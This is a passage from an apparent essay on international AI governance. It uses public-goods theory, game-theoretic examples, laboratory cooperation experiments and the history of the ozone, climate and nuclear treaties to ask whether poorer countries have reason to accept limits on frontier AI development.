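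It's hard to infer from these answers what people think about frontier limits. Someone can trust a chatbot to explain a school assignment and still be horrified by a 5 percent chance of extinction, and neither survey asked people to weigh such a risk against income. Only about one adult in eight in India and Kenya told Pew they had heard a lot about AI. Online surveys in emerging economies also tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and the poorest countries are mostly missing.

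Governments have been clearer. On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown, BRICS leaders adopted a joint declaration in New Delhi. The group includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members such as Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia. Zhang (2026), in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, reports that the leaders recognized "immense opportunities" in AI for economic growth and sustainable development. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) describes developing countries' hope of skipping whole stages of technology.

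According to Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, BRICS leaders acknowledged AI risks and called for safety and security, but proposed no restraint on frontier development. In a 2025 statement on AI governance, they had similarly called for rules that would reduce potential risks and also meet the needs of the Global South. In October 2026, members of the BRICS countries' parliaments again backed equitable access to AI, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

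The declaration is poor evidence that poorer countries have considered frontier limits and rejected them. Diplomats had negotiated most of it before Amodei's essay appeared, although they had known about the Hugging Face attack since July. BRICS also works by consensus, so any member can block a sentence, including China, an incumbent with frontier companies of its own. At the same summit, Xi Jinping offered to support a BRICS open-source AI community with cooperation on large language models (Raj, 2026, *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*). Other members had reason to welcome that offer, whatever they thought about the danger.

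India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, complained mostly about who makes the decisions. The Pioneer's *BRICS adopts New Delhi Declaration as Modi seeks stronger Global South role* (2026) reports his view that developing countries are badly exposed to global crises but have little say in how the world handles them. He wanted them to have an equal part in setting international rules for AI. The declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), calls in general terms for developing countries to have more say in global decisions. A government could hold this view and still want strict limits, as long as it helped to write them.

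Mithun MK argues that India should join a temporary pacing agreement with the United States, China and other frontier states, with outside inspectors and a fixed review date. The agreement would have to come with wider access to AI, public computing and systems in local languages, because otherwise a pause would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This is one Indian commentator's opinion, but it shows that people can take both the danger and the ladder-pulling charge seriously.

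### Leaders and the people they speak for

A government's enthusiasm for AI may also reflect how long its leaders expect to be in office. Suppose a president has a 20 percent chance of losing power each year and cares only about what happens before then. That president would give a catastrophe five years away about a third of its full weight, or about a fifth after adding a 10 percent discount rate. The president would get the credit for a new data center next year but would probably be out of office by the time of the catastrophe.

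Leaders who expect to stay in power don't necessarily have better incentives. A ruler may want advanced AI because it would make opponents easier to watch. A leader's age also affects these incentives. Paul Biya won another term as president of Cameroon in 2025 at 92, in a country where the median age is about 19. By Bostrom's reasoning, a 92-year-old has strong reason to hurry, since a treatment for aging that arrives in ten years will probably come too late for him.

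Poor people, and not only politicians, often make choices that look very impatient. A mother in Douala may borrow at 30 percent a year to pay for medicine, and she might well vote for whoever promises jobs soonest. But she borrows because her child is ill and she has no savings, so the interest rate she accepts is a poor guide to how much she would mind that child dying in 2031.

Her elected government can still have good reasons for putting jobs and medicine first, and foreigners who think it is neglecting AI risk have no better claim to speak for her. They could at least find out what she thinks. A useful survey would describe the likely gains to people in Cameroon and how long those gains might take to arrive, then ask how much danger respondents would accept in return.

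## Global public goods: who must take part and who should pay

People in Cameroon might want strict limits on frontier AI while their government refuses to accept any. If American and Chinese companies slow down, Cameroon becomes safer whether or not it commits to limits itself, so its government can leave that to others. Economists call this free-riding, and it is the usual problem with public goods. The theory of public goods bears on premise 2 of the shared-danger reply because it helps show which countries must take part for frontier limits to work. It also shows when paying a country to join makes sense.

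### Two tests of a public good

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can keep others from enjoying. Fish in the open ocean fail the first test, because a fish caught by one boat is gone for the rest. A satellite television channel fails the second, because the broadcaster can scramble the signal for anyone who hasn't paid. The eradication of smallpox passes both. Nobody has caught the disease since 1978, Canadians' safety from it takes nothing away from Chadians, and no company could sell that safety in Canada and withhold it from Chad.

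Protection from the worst AI catastrophes also passes both tests. If frontier limits stopped someone from using AI to make a pathogen, Malawi would escape the pandemic along with everyone else. But the benefits of AI fail the second test, since a company can refuse to sell its model in Malawi or charge more than anyone there can pay. Economists call goods like this club goods. Malawi would get the protection automatically, but it would have to buy or bargain for its share of the benefits. That may be part of why BRICS leaders talk much more about access to AI than about slowing it down.

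### The best effort and the weakest link

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods differ in how people's efforts combine. He imagined an island where each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the family that does the least. Missile defense works the opposite way. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit is enough, even if the others miss.

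Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied this idea to the whole world in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He added goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as not using nuclear weapons. The examples of global goods below come from his table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces.

| Type of good | What decides the supply | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | The most successful country or group | Defense against asteroids | Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI |
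| Weakest link | The least successful country | Eradicating a disease | Keeping thieves away from every copy of a dangerous model |
| Sum of efforts | Everyone's total | Cutting greenhouse gases | Collecting reports of AI accidents |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Frontier limits |

Safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. One laboratory in London could find a way to stop models from escaping and publish it for everyone. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of controlling superintelligence in this category, and expects some governments to work on it for their own sake if they aren't racing each other. Late-developing countries wouldn't have to contribute anything. But a discovery only helps if developers use it, so safety again depends on the weakest link. One careless company could ignore the London method and lose control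 of its model.

Frontier limits are a form of mutual restraint, and a single developer who ignores them can cause the catastrophe. However, only those who could build something above the limit need to hold back. Smallpox eradication, by contrast, needed every country because the virus could survive in any of them. Malawi can't train a frontier model, so its promise not to train one would make no one safer.

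Fairly few countries therefore need to take part. They are the United States, China, and any other country with a capable company, a large stock of advanced chips, or data centers to which a company could move. India, Brazil and some Gulf states could soon be among them. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest basic safety and monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. That's sensible for preventing accidents in power grids and hospitals, but a cap on frontier training could work without most of the world's governments.

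### One developer outside the limits

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and limits would cut a developer's chance to half a percent. These invented numbers illustrate how much difference a single holdout could make.

| Who follows the limits | Chance that somebody causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% |
| Four developers, while the fifth carries on as before | 3.9% |
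| Four developers, while the fifth becomes three times as dangerous | 7.9% |
| All five | 2.5% |

If the holdout carries on as before, the limits still remove most of the danger. But the holdout might attract investors, customers and impatient engineers from the other four, and take more risks as it pulls ahead. If its own chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 2 percent to about 8 percent, the limits would have achieved nothing. Premise 2 can therefore still be true with a holdout, but probably not if the holdout comes to dominate the race.

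The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example with two rival countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction. If the rival does, the chance is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent. If you expected the rival to rush, you would have good reason to rush too, since a 50 percent risk is better than a 60 percent one. But if the rival held back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and even a fairly ruthless government might decide that winning wasn't worth that.

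Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. It is more hopeful than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. But the situation is a stag hunt only if both governments believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that a government that doesn't believe in it might rush regardless, and wouldn't want a deal in which everyone slowed down.

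A holdout that is far behind may still catch up. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, and by one estimate that Carlsmith cites, the amount required halves about every 8 months. If the leaders stop and an outsider has a share s of their computing power, the time it needs to draw level is roughly

T = h × log₂(1/s)

where h is the halving time. An outsider with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would need about 27 months, and one with a hundredth about 53 months. The estimate of the halving time is uncertain, and its plausible range of 5 to 14 months means that the first outsider could take anywhere from 17 to 47 months. Progress might also slow during a pause, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, or speed up if AI took over more of the research.

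Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition controlling computing power could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades. Inspectors can find a huge data center more easily than they can find a few people improving an algorithm. The coalition could tighten its limits on computing power as algorithms improved, though this would eventually restrict a wider range of ordinary uses.

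A pact without China would gain much less time. If American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei says, limits on American companies alone would put Chinese companies at the frontier within about a year. Even a short delay could be useful if people used it for vaccines, software repairs and safety research. But if Ghana's government accepted some sacrifice for the delay, it could reasonably ask what the incumbents planned to do with the time.

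### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run these open-weight models, alter them, and remove their safeguards.

Conditions on releasing AI models are very fragile. If nine companies keep a model that could help design a pathogen behind strict filters and a tenth publishes an equally capable one, an attacker will use the tenth company's. Every country's protection then depends on the least careful publisher. A firm in Lilongwe may welcome the free model, but people there would still be exposed to what someone in Europe did with it.

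Open weights also shorten the catch-up times above. An outsider can start from a published model and skip the most compute-intensive stage of training, so it needs less computing power than the formula assumes. But it still has to improve on the published model to pass a cap, and that may take a lot of chips.

A limit on training is harder to defeat by publishing model weights than a condition on release is, because if every capable developer stops below a certain level, nobody has a model above that level to publish. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their participation matters at least as much for limits on release as for limits on training. Getting it would be difficult, since China has been offering open models to other BRICS countries as a kind of development aid.

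### Wanting limits on everyone else

Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to a late-developing country with some data centers and good engineers, such as Brazil. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent without limits, 4 percent if limits apply only to the incumbents, and 3 percent if they apply to Brazil as well. Following the limits would do Brazil 2 units of harm.

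| Arrangement | Expected loss from catastrophe | Cost of following the limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Limits on the incumbents only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Limits on everyone | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Brazil gains 6 when the incumbents accept limits, then loses 1 if it accepts them too. Self-interest therefore gives it a strong reason to want limits on OpenAI and DeepSeek (a Chinese AI company) and a reason to refuse them for itself. It can consistently hold both positions while believing that the danger is real.

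This is a serious gap in the shared-danger reply. According to Step 4, late-developing countries have their own reasons to want frontier limits, but people who use the reply usually want those countries to accept limits too. The danger gives Brazil a reason to accept them only if the incumbents won't act without Brazil. If the choice is between limits on everyone and no limits, Brazil should accept the limits, because 5 is better than 10. If the incumbents will limit themselves anyway, Brazil should stay out.

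Now suppose that Brazil matters more. Companies that dislike the limits would move to São Paulo, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent if Brazil stayed outside. Staying out would then cost it 8 and joining would cost 5, so it should join even if nobody offers it anything. In general, a country should join when

(risk if it stays out − risk if it joins) × its loss from catastrophe > its cost of following the limits

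With Brazil's numbers, joining is worthwhile for the country only if it lowers the risk by more than 2 percentage points. So the countries with the best reasons of their own to accept limits are those that could do the most damage without them. They also have the best chance of someday building frontier AI, and so the most reason to object to the limits as ladder-pulling.

The game leaves out what Brazil would lose from limits on others. If slower progress in California delayed medicines and better crops, and the delay meant a loss of 3 for Brazilians, they would gain 3 from limits on the incumbents instead of 6. If they lost more than 6, Brazil would prefer no limits on anyone. For Malawi, which trains no frontier models, this delay is nearly all it would lose from limits.

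### Paying a country to join

In the original version of the game, joining leaves Brazil 1 worse off than staying out, so a payment of more than 1 would make joining the better choice. If the incumbents paid it 1.5, Brazil would lose 3.5 overall by joining and 4 by staying out.

Paying Brazil to join benefits the incumbents only if a catastrophe would cost them enough. Brazil's participation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 4 to 3 percent. If a catastrophe would cost the incumbents 1,000 in total, that reduction is worth 10 to them, and any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both sides better off. If it would cost them less than 100, the reduction is worth less than 1, the least Brazil would accept, and they should let Brazil stay out.

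They might still fail to pay, because Brazil's membership is a public good for them too. Two governments that each stood to lose 500 would each gain 5, so either would be willing to pay alone. If the same total loss were split equally among 20 governments, each would gain only 0.5, and they might all wait for somebody else to pay. Having so few incumbents therefore makes payment more likely. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to supply the good alone, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states might act this way on AI safety.

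In Barrett's table, goods supplied by mutual restraint don't need cost sharing, unlike cuts in greenhouse gases, where he expects rich countries to help poor ones. That seems right when restraint costs little, and most countries save money by not building nuclear weapons. It's less convincing when a country would have to give up a promising industry. Richer countries did pay poorer ones to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

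Threats could also get countries to join. If members imposed trade penalties of more than 1 on Brazil for staying out, it would join, but its loss would be 5 instead of the 3.5 it would bear with payments. Brazilian officials would almost certainly notice the difference. A penalty that cut off access to chips or models would also be an access control.

A generous fund might encourage governments to start the programs it was supposed to prevent, because a country that becomes able to build dangerous AI can ask to be paid for accepting limits. In the version where companies would move to São Paulo, Brazil should join without payment, but its participation is worth 50 to the incumbents, so it has a strong reason to hide its willingness. A country that joins for the money also isn't acting on its own reasons in the sense of step 4.

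### Rich and poor players in the laboratory

People don't always behave as these calculations suggest. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues tested students with a game designed for climate change. They put the students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, everyone faced the same chance of losing all of that money.

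When the chance of loss was 90 percent, students who each gave €20 kept €20, while a student in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €4. Yet only five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did when the chance was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent, though at 10 percent giving nothing was the better bet. So a group can fail to prevent a disaster that all its members see coming and can afford to stop.

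Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, made some of the 240 players richer than others. A computer played the first three rounds. In unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, leaving the poor players with €28 and the rich ones with €40 when they began making their own choices. Groups that missed the target faced a 50 percent chance of loss. Two of ten unequal groups reached the target, compared with five of ten equal groups. When players could announce what they intended to give, six of ten unequal groups and seven of ten equal groups succeeded.

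With ten groups of each kind, the gap between two and five could easily be luck. Comparing the successful unequal groups with the failing ones is more informative. In the successful groups, the rich made up for their head start, and rich and poor gave about €20 each over the whole game. In the failing groups, the rich gave €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also gave more in their first free round, €3.17 compared with €2.06. When the rich held back, the poor mostly didn't make up the shortfall. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor and 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more.

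*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also report experiments in which the poorer players contributed a disproportionately large amount.

Unequal risk can harm cooperation more than unequal wealth. Oxford biologists Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Robert May and Stuart West tested both in 2013. In their unequal groups, two rich players had 80 units each, four poor players had 20 each, and the group had to raise 120. When the poor were also more likely to lose their money if the group failed, only one of eight groups succeeded. Eighteen of 24 groups succeeded in the other three arrangements, where everyone was equal, only wealth was unequal, or the rich faced the greater risk.

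The rich players' contributions account for most of this. They gave 56 percent of their money when everyone faced the same risk, and 36 percent when they were safer than the poor. When the rich gave 36 percent, the poor would have had to give more than three-quarters of their own money for the group to reach the target. If the danger is an AI-assisted pandemic, the incumbents are in much the same position as the safer rich players, since they have better hospitals and get vaccines first. In the extreme form of loss of control, they would be no safer than anyone else, so they would have more reason to pay.

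The result may depend on combining the two inequalities. In *Luck framing supports the avoidance of collective disaster*, Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues put players in groups of four, with £10 each and a shared target of £24. If a group missed the target, two players had a 50 percent chance of losing the money they had kept, and the other two had a 90 percent chance. The safer players gave about as much as the vulnerable ones, although a safer player could expect to keep £5 by giving nothing even if the group failed, and only £4 by paying an equal share. The reason for the difference in risk mattered more. When a lottery decided who was vulnerable, 76 percent of groups met the target, compared with 40 percent when performance on a task decided it. Rich countries may therefore do less for poorer ones if they blame those countries' weak hospitals on bad government rather than bad luck.

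### A danger that nobody can locate

In the games above, everybody knew how much the group had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) removed that certainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. Before buying, players could propose a target and pledge an amount.

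When groups knew the threshold, they avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games, even when they didn't know exactly how much they stood to lose. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the 20 groups avoided it. Players in those groups pledged about 16 chips each but bought about 8.

The payoffs explain the collapse. If a player knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others will buy 135, spending €6 on the last 15 saves the player €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for that chip and gains 20 cents on average, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip pays each player. The ten players together gain €2, so the group should keep buying, but each player is better off if someone else does.

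In a follow-up, the same researchers narrowed the range. With a threshold between 145 and 155, a chip in that range was worth more than it cost, and four of ten groups bought enough to be certain of safety. With a threshold between 140 and 160, a chip in that range was again worth less than it cost, and every group failed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports that later experiments also found that coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain, although an uncertain threshold is still better than none.

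This is a problem for frontier limits, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can lose control of it. Governments could agree on a number, perhaps using the perplexity score that OpenAI suggests. But unless they believed that the danger began there, each would be tempted to let its own companies slightly exceed the limit, since a slightly better model would add only slightly to the risk. Barrett and Dannenberg advise climate negotiators to rely less on fear of the threshold and more on treaties that make staying out costly, for example through trade restrictions.

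### From students to governments

Games played by students with €40 are a weak basis for predicting treaties, and Tavoni and colleagues themselves urge caution. One of them, writing for the LSE, defends such games by arguing that nobody has real-world data on the alternatives to existing climate negotiations. That is a fair reason to run the experiments, but it doesn't make the results more reliable as forecasts.

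Governments have some advantages over the students. They deal with one another for decades, know who broke a promise, and can inspect, pay and punish each other. But their leaders answer to voters or generals, which may make agreement harder. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016) describes a version with 630 students in which some groups acted through representatives. People tended to choose selfish representatives, who gave little and left fairer players to make up the shortfall. Voters in an incumbent country might choose similar leaders.

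In most of the games, only the total contribution counts, so one player can make up for another who gives little. Frontier limits don't work this way, and that difference matters more than the players' age. If Anthropic pauses for twice as long, that doesn't cancel the danger from a company that never pauses, and may even help that company get ahead. So the experiments are better evidence about who will pay for safety research, inspections and side payments than about who will stop training models. On payment, they suggest that incumbents who want poorer countries to contribute should pay first and visibly.

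### What the label leaves out

Some of the most respected people in AI have adopted the language of public goods. In September 2024, scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, issued a statement from a meeting in Venice. It argues that AI's dangers are global and therefore make it necessary "to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, reprints its three recommendations:

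- an international body that brings together national safety authorities and gets states to adopt minimum measures, such as registering models;
- a duty on frontier developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross agreed red lines;
- independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually worth a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

The Venice statement calls on states, companies, philanthropists and experts to support the funds, but doesn't say how countries should divide the bill. It also suggests that members could make access to their markets conditional on following global standards. That might keep Brazil from free-riding, but it could also penalize countries that had little part in writing the standards.

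Blomquist and colleagues, 16 researchers from institutions that include Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University, examined the label "global public good" as applied to AI safety. They think the label helps explain why companies spend too little on safety, since a company pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. They also think it can justify public money and international coordination. But they see several ways the label could go wrong, so they list research questions instead of recommending policies.

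One problem with treating AI safety as a global public good is that it can spread responsibility too thinly. A handful of companies and two governments create most of the danger, but because everyone benefits from safety, it's easy to assume that everyone is responsible for it. Everyone benefits when a factory doesn't poison a river, but we don't usually ask the villagers downstream to help pay for the filter. Brazil's game shows that those who benefit, those who have to act and those who should pay can be three different groups.

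Calling AI safety a global public good also suggests that safety work is easy to share. The researchers warn that this work often makes a model more capable too, so a government that leads in AI may keep the results secret. Methods that could protect everyone would then become another club good. The researchers also worry that safety requirements could hold back poverty reduction, and doubt that developing countries' governments can ignore this because they are promised abundance later.

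A further difficulty is that everyone gets the same amount of a public good, even if they want different amounts. A pacifist gets the same army as everyone else and can't choose a smaller one. If a worldwide limit delays new models by ten years, Malawians must wait ten years too, even if a two-year delay would have suited them better. A poor country can have good reason to want less safety than a rich one, even if it would cost both the same share of their income. Two countries that both sincerely want limits may therefore still disagree about how strict to make them, and calling safety a public good doesn't settle which country's preference should prevail.

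## How poorer countries responded to earlier shared dangers

Poorer countries have had to decide before whether a shared danger justified limits. Chemicals from refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, greenhouse gases were warming the climate, and a nuclear war could cause famine far from the fighting. If the shared-danger reply is right about how governments see their interests, these dangers should have made poorer countries want limits. For each danger, it is useful to know whether governments accepted that it was real, who asked for limits, whom the limits bound, and what anyone paid.

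### Ozone and the price of joining

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs and gave developing countries that used little of them an extra ten years to comply.

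China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four, and both countries had hundreds of millions of people who might soon want a refrigerator. Doubt about the science was not the main obstacle. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) quotes a Chinese environmental official who said that the Chinese would suffer the most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would keep making the chemicals anyway because "the call for modernization is so irresistible".

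The rich countries asking for limits had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs. India's government thought they should solve the problem they had caused. It also worried about having to buy replacement chemicals from foreign companies, which critics called green imperialism. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records similar complaints from countries that had already joined. One developing country's delegate made more or less the ladder-pulling charge, saying that the country's CFC quota had forced it to turn away investors.

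Rich countries had to take these complaints seriously, because growth in a few large developing countries could have undone their own cuts. At the London meeting in June 1990, the members agreed that rich countries would stop using the main CFCs by 2000. They also confirmed the ten-year grace period, which gave developing countries until 2010. A new fund would cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. Rich and developing countries each got seven seats on its committee, and a contested decision needed a majority in each group.

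In the amendment, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), the members also accepted that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on getting the money and technology. If a government couldn't comply because the help was inadequate, it could notify the other members, who then had to meet to consider the problem before starting proceedings against it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

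In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009), Scott Barrett explains why this worked. The payments left developing countries that joined no worse off than they would have been without the treaty. Trade bans made staying out costly. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Non-members could expect to lose more customers and suppliers as more countries joined. They had good reason to believe that members would enforce the bans, since members didn't want production to move to countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the bans.

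India's decision is therefore poor evidence for step 4 of the shared-danger reply. India presumably benefited when other countries stopped using CFCs, but it didn't accept limits on itself until other governments offered money and threatened its trade. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives both as reasons India joined.

The trade bans were a lot like access controls, except that a country could escape them by accepting the same rules as everyone else. US controls on advanced chips don't give China that option.

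Smaller countries offer better support for the reply. At least 20 developing countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, had joined the Montreal Protocol before its fund existed. But most of them had little or no CFC industry to lose, and they had ten years before they had to make cuts. They may also have had less to fear from ozone loss. Pfluger's claim that it harms all nations equally is an overstatement. Delegates in London heard that ozone over parts of Europe and Canada was declining by nearly half a percent a year, about twice as fast as near the equator. Pale skin is also more vulnerable to the resulting cancers.

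The Montreal Protocol has achieved a lot for little money. The Multilateral Fund's budgets from 1991 to 2026 total about $6.2 billion, including some money carried over between periods. Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Donors have recently become less generous. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, partly to replace newer chemicals that warm the climate, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, only $360 million of it new. A government that accepts AI limits in return for payments should therefore ask what happens if the payments shrink. The London rule that ties developing countries' duties to the help they receive would be worth copying.

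### Tuvalu, India and the climate

At the London ozone meeting, the delegate from Trinidad and Tobago asked that small islands and low-lying countries be explicitly represented in future decisions, because environmental change threatened them so much. Later that year such countries formed the Alliance of Small Island States. They went on to demand stricter limits on warming than most rich countries wanted.

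Rich countries mostly favored a limit of 2°C above preindustrial temperatures. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, since the extra half degree could make some of them uninhabitable. Tuvalu's highest point is less than five meters above the sea. At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, Tuvalu proposed a binding agreement that would also have put obligations on large developing countries, and China and India opposed it. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries compromised by agreeing to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but each government chose its own emissions target.

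China and India mainly argued that rich countries had caused most of global warming and that poorer ones still needed room to grow. Neither country denied that warming was dangerous. The Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) gave an early and influential version of this argument in *Global warming in an unequal world*, where they called the idea that developing countries must share the blame "environmental colonialism".

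Agarwal and Narain were responding to the World Resources Institute, a research organization in Washington, which had calculated that developing countries were responsible for nearly half of global warming. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, so the institute had to divide this absorption among countries. Down To Earth's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* explains that the institute gave each country a share in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain thought everyone on Earth had an equal claim to the absorption, and divided it by population instead.

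Suppose the world emits 100 tonnes and nature absorbs 50. Suppose also that rich countries, with 20 percent of the people, emit 70 tonnes and poor countries emit the other 30.

| How to divide the absorption | Rich countries' remaining emissions | Poor countries' remaining emissions |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to emissions | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes |
| In proportion to population | 60 tonnes | None, with 10 tonnes of credit to spare |

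Both rows use the same measurements, but poor countries' share of the problem falls from 30 percent to zero. With the real figures, China's share fell from 6.4 percent to 0.57 percent, according to the copy of the article on the India Environment Portal, and developed countries' share rose from 52.6 to 67 percent.

Agarwal and Narain accepted limits and proposed a worldwide system of tradeable permits to emit greenhouse gases. If each country's permits depended on its population, India could sell the ones it didn't need, and rich countries would be paying for something that belonged to Indians instead of giving them aid. Agarwal objected to the ozone treaty on similar grounds, telling Multinational Monitor (1994) that countries should share the environment according to principles of entitlement and liability.

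No such system exists, and India has relied heavily on coal. Shortly before the Paris Agreement, it announced plans to double coal production, and Inside Climate News quotes Barrett as saying the rest of the world "just pretty much shrugged its shoulders". Some Indian officials might add, like Schelling, that growth itself protects against a warmer climate.

The shared-danger reply weighs what a country could lose from the danger against what it would lose from limits, and this comparison explains why Tuvalu and India disagreed. Tuvalu could lose almost everything to climate change and emits almost nothing, so strict emissions limits would cost it very little. India could also lose a great deal, but limits would cost it much more. Both governments followed their interests, which differed despite the shared danger. Late-developing countries could split over AI in the same way, with Malawi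 closer to Tuvalu's position and India again defending its economic growth.

The islands have had less success in getting others to act, or to pay. The United Nations fund for climate damage in developing countries had $817 million in pledges by early 2026 (Climate Funds Update, 2026), less than the ozone fund's budget for 2024 to 2026. In 2024, the world was about 1.55°C warmer than in preindustrial times, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The 1.5°C goal refers to a long-term average, so countries haven't formally missed it, but they probably will. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 talks in Antalya, expressed deep concern that warming would peak above 1.5°C.

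Governments did not agree to adopt even that draft (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which had threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They were writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and European negotiators would no doubt give a different account.

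Vanuatu, another Pacific island state, led a campaign, begun by law students in the region, for an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. At the hearings, China, India, the United States and several other large emitters argued in various ways that the climate treaties already settled what countries had to do. In July 2025 the judges unanimously rejected that argument and held that countries also have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a country that breaches this duty may owe reparations. They also treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal.

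The opinion isn't binding, and nobody can make a large emitter follow it. Still, a country with no bargaining power got the world's highest court to say that limiting emissions was a legal duty. A late-developing country might try something similar against a government that let its companies build dangerous AI, although the court's reasoning was about the environment.

### Nuclear famine and the ban treaty

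A nuclear war could starve people in countries that had no part in it. Soot from burning cities would rise too high in the atmosphere for rain to wash it out and would block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University used models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would run out of food.

| War | Nuclear weapons used | People killed directly | People without food by the end of the second year |
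|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller war | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger war | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and their allies | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the two larger wars, about fifteen times as many people would face starvation as the bombs would kill. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that each one shares out its own supply to keep as many people alive as possible. Harvests would shrink most in the far north, including Russia and much of the United States. Farmers nearer the equator would lose less, but African and Middle Eastern countries that import a lot of food would suffer badly if exporters stopped selling it.

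The amount of soot is disputed. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modeled a war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. The famine estimates also leave out some ways of adapting, such as planting crops that tolerate cold. But even a tenth of the estimated deaths from the smallest war would make the famine one of the worst in history.

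Earlier estimates that one or two billion people were at risk helped change how governments discussed nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Diplomats who usually talked about deterrence and the balance between the great powers heard from doctors, climate scientists and survivors, and concluded that no government or relief organization could cope with the aftermath. Attendance grew from 127 countries at the first conference to 158 at the third, where Austria pledged to work for a ban.

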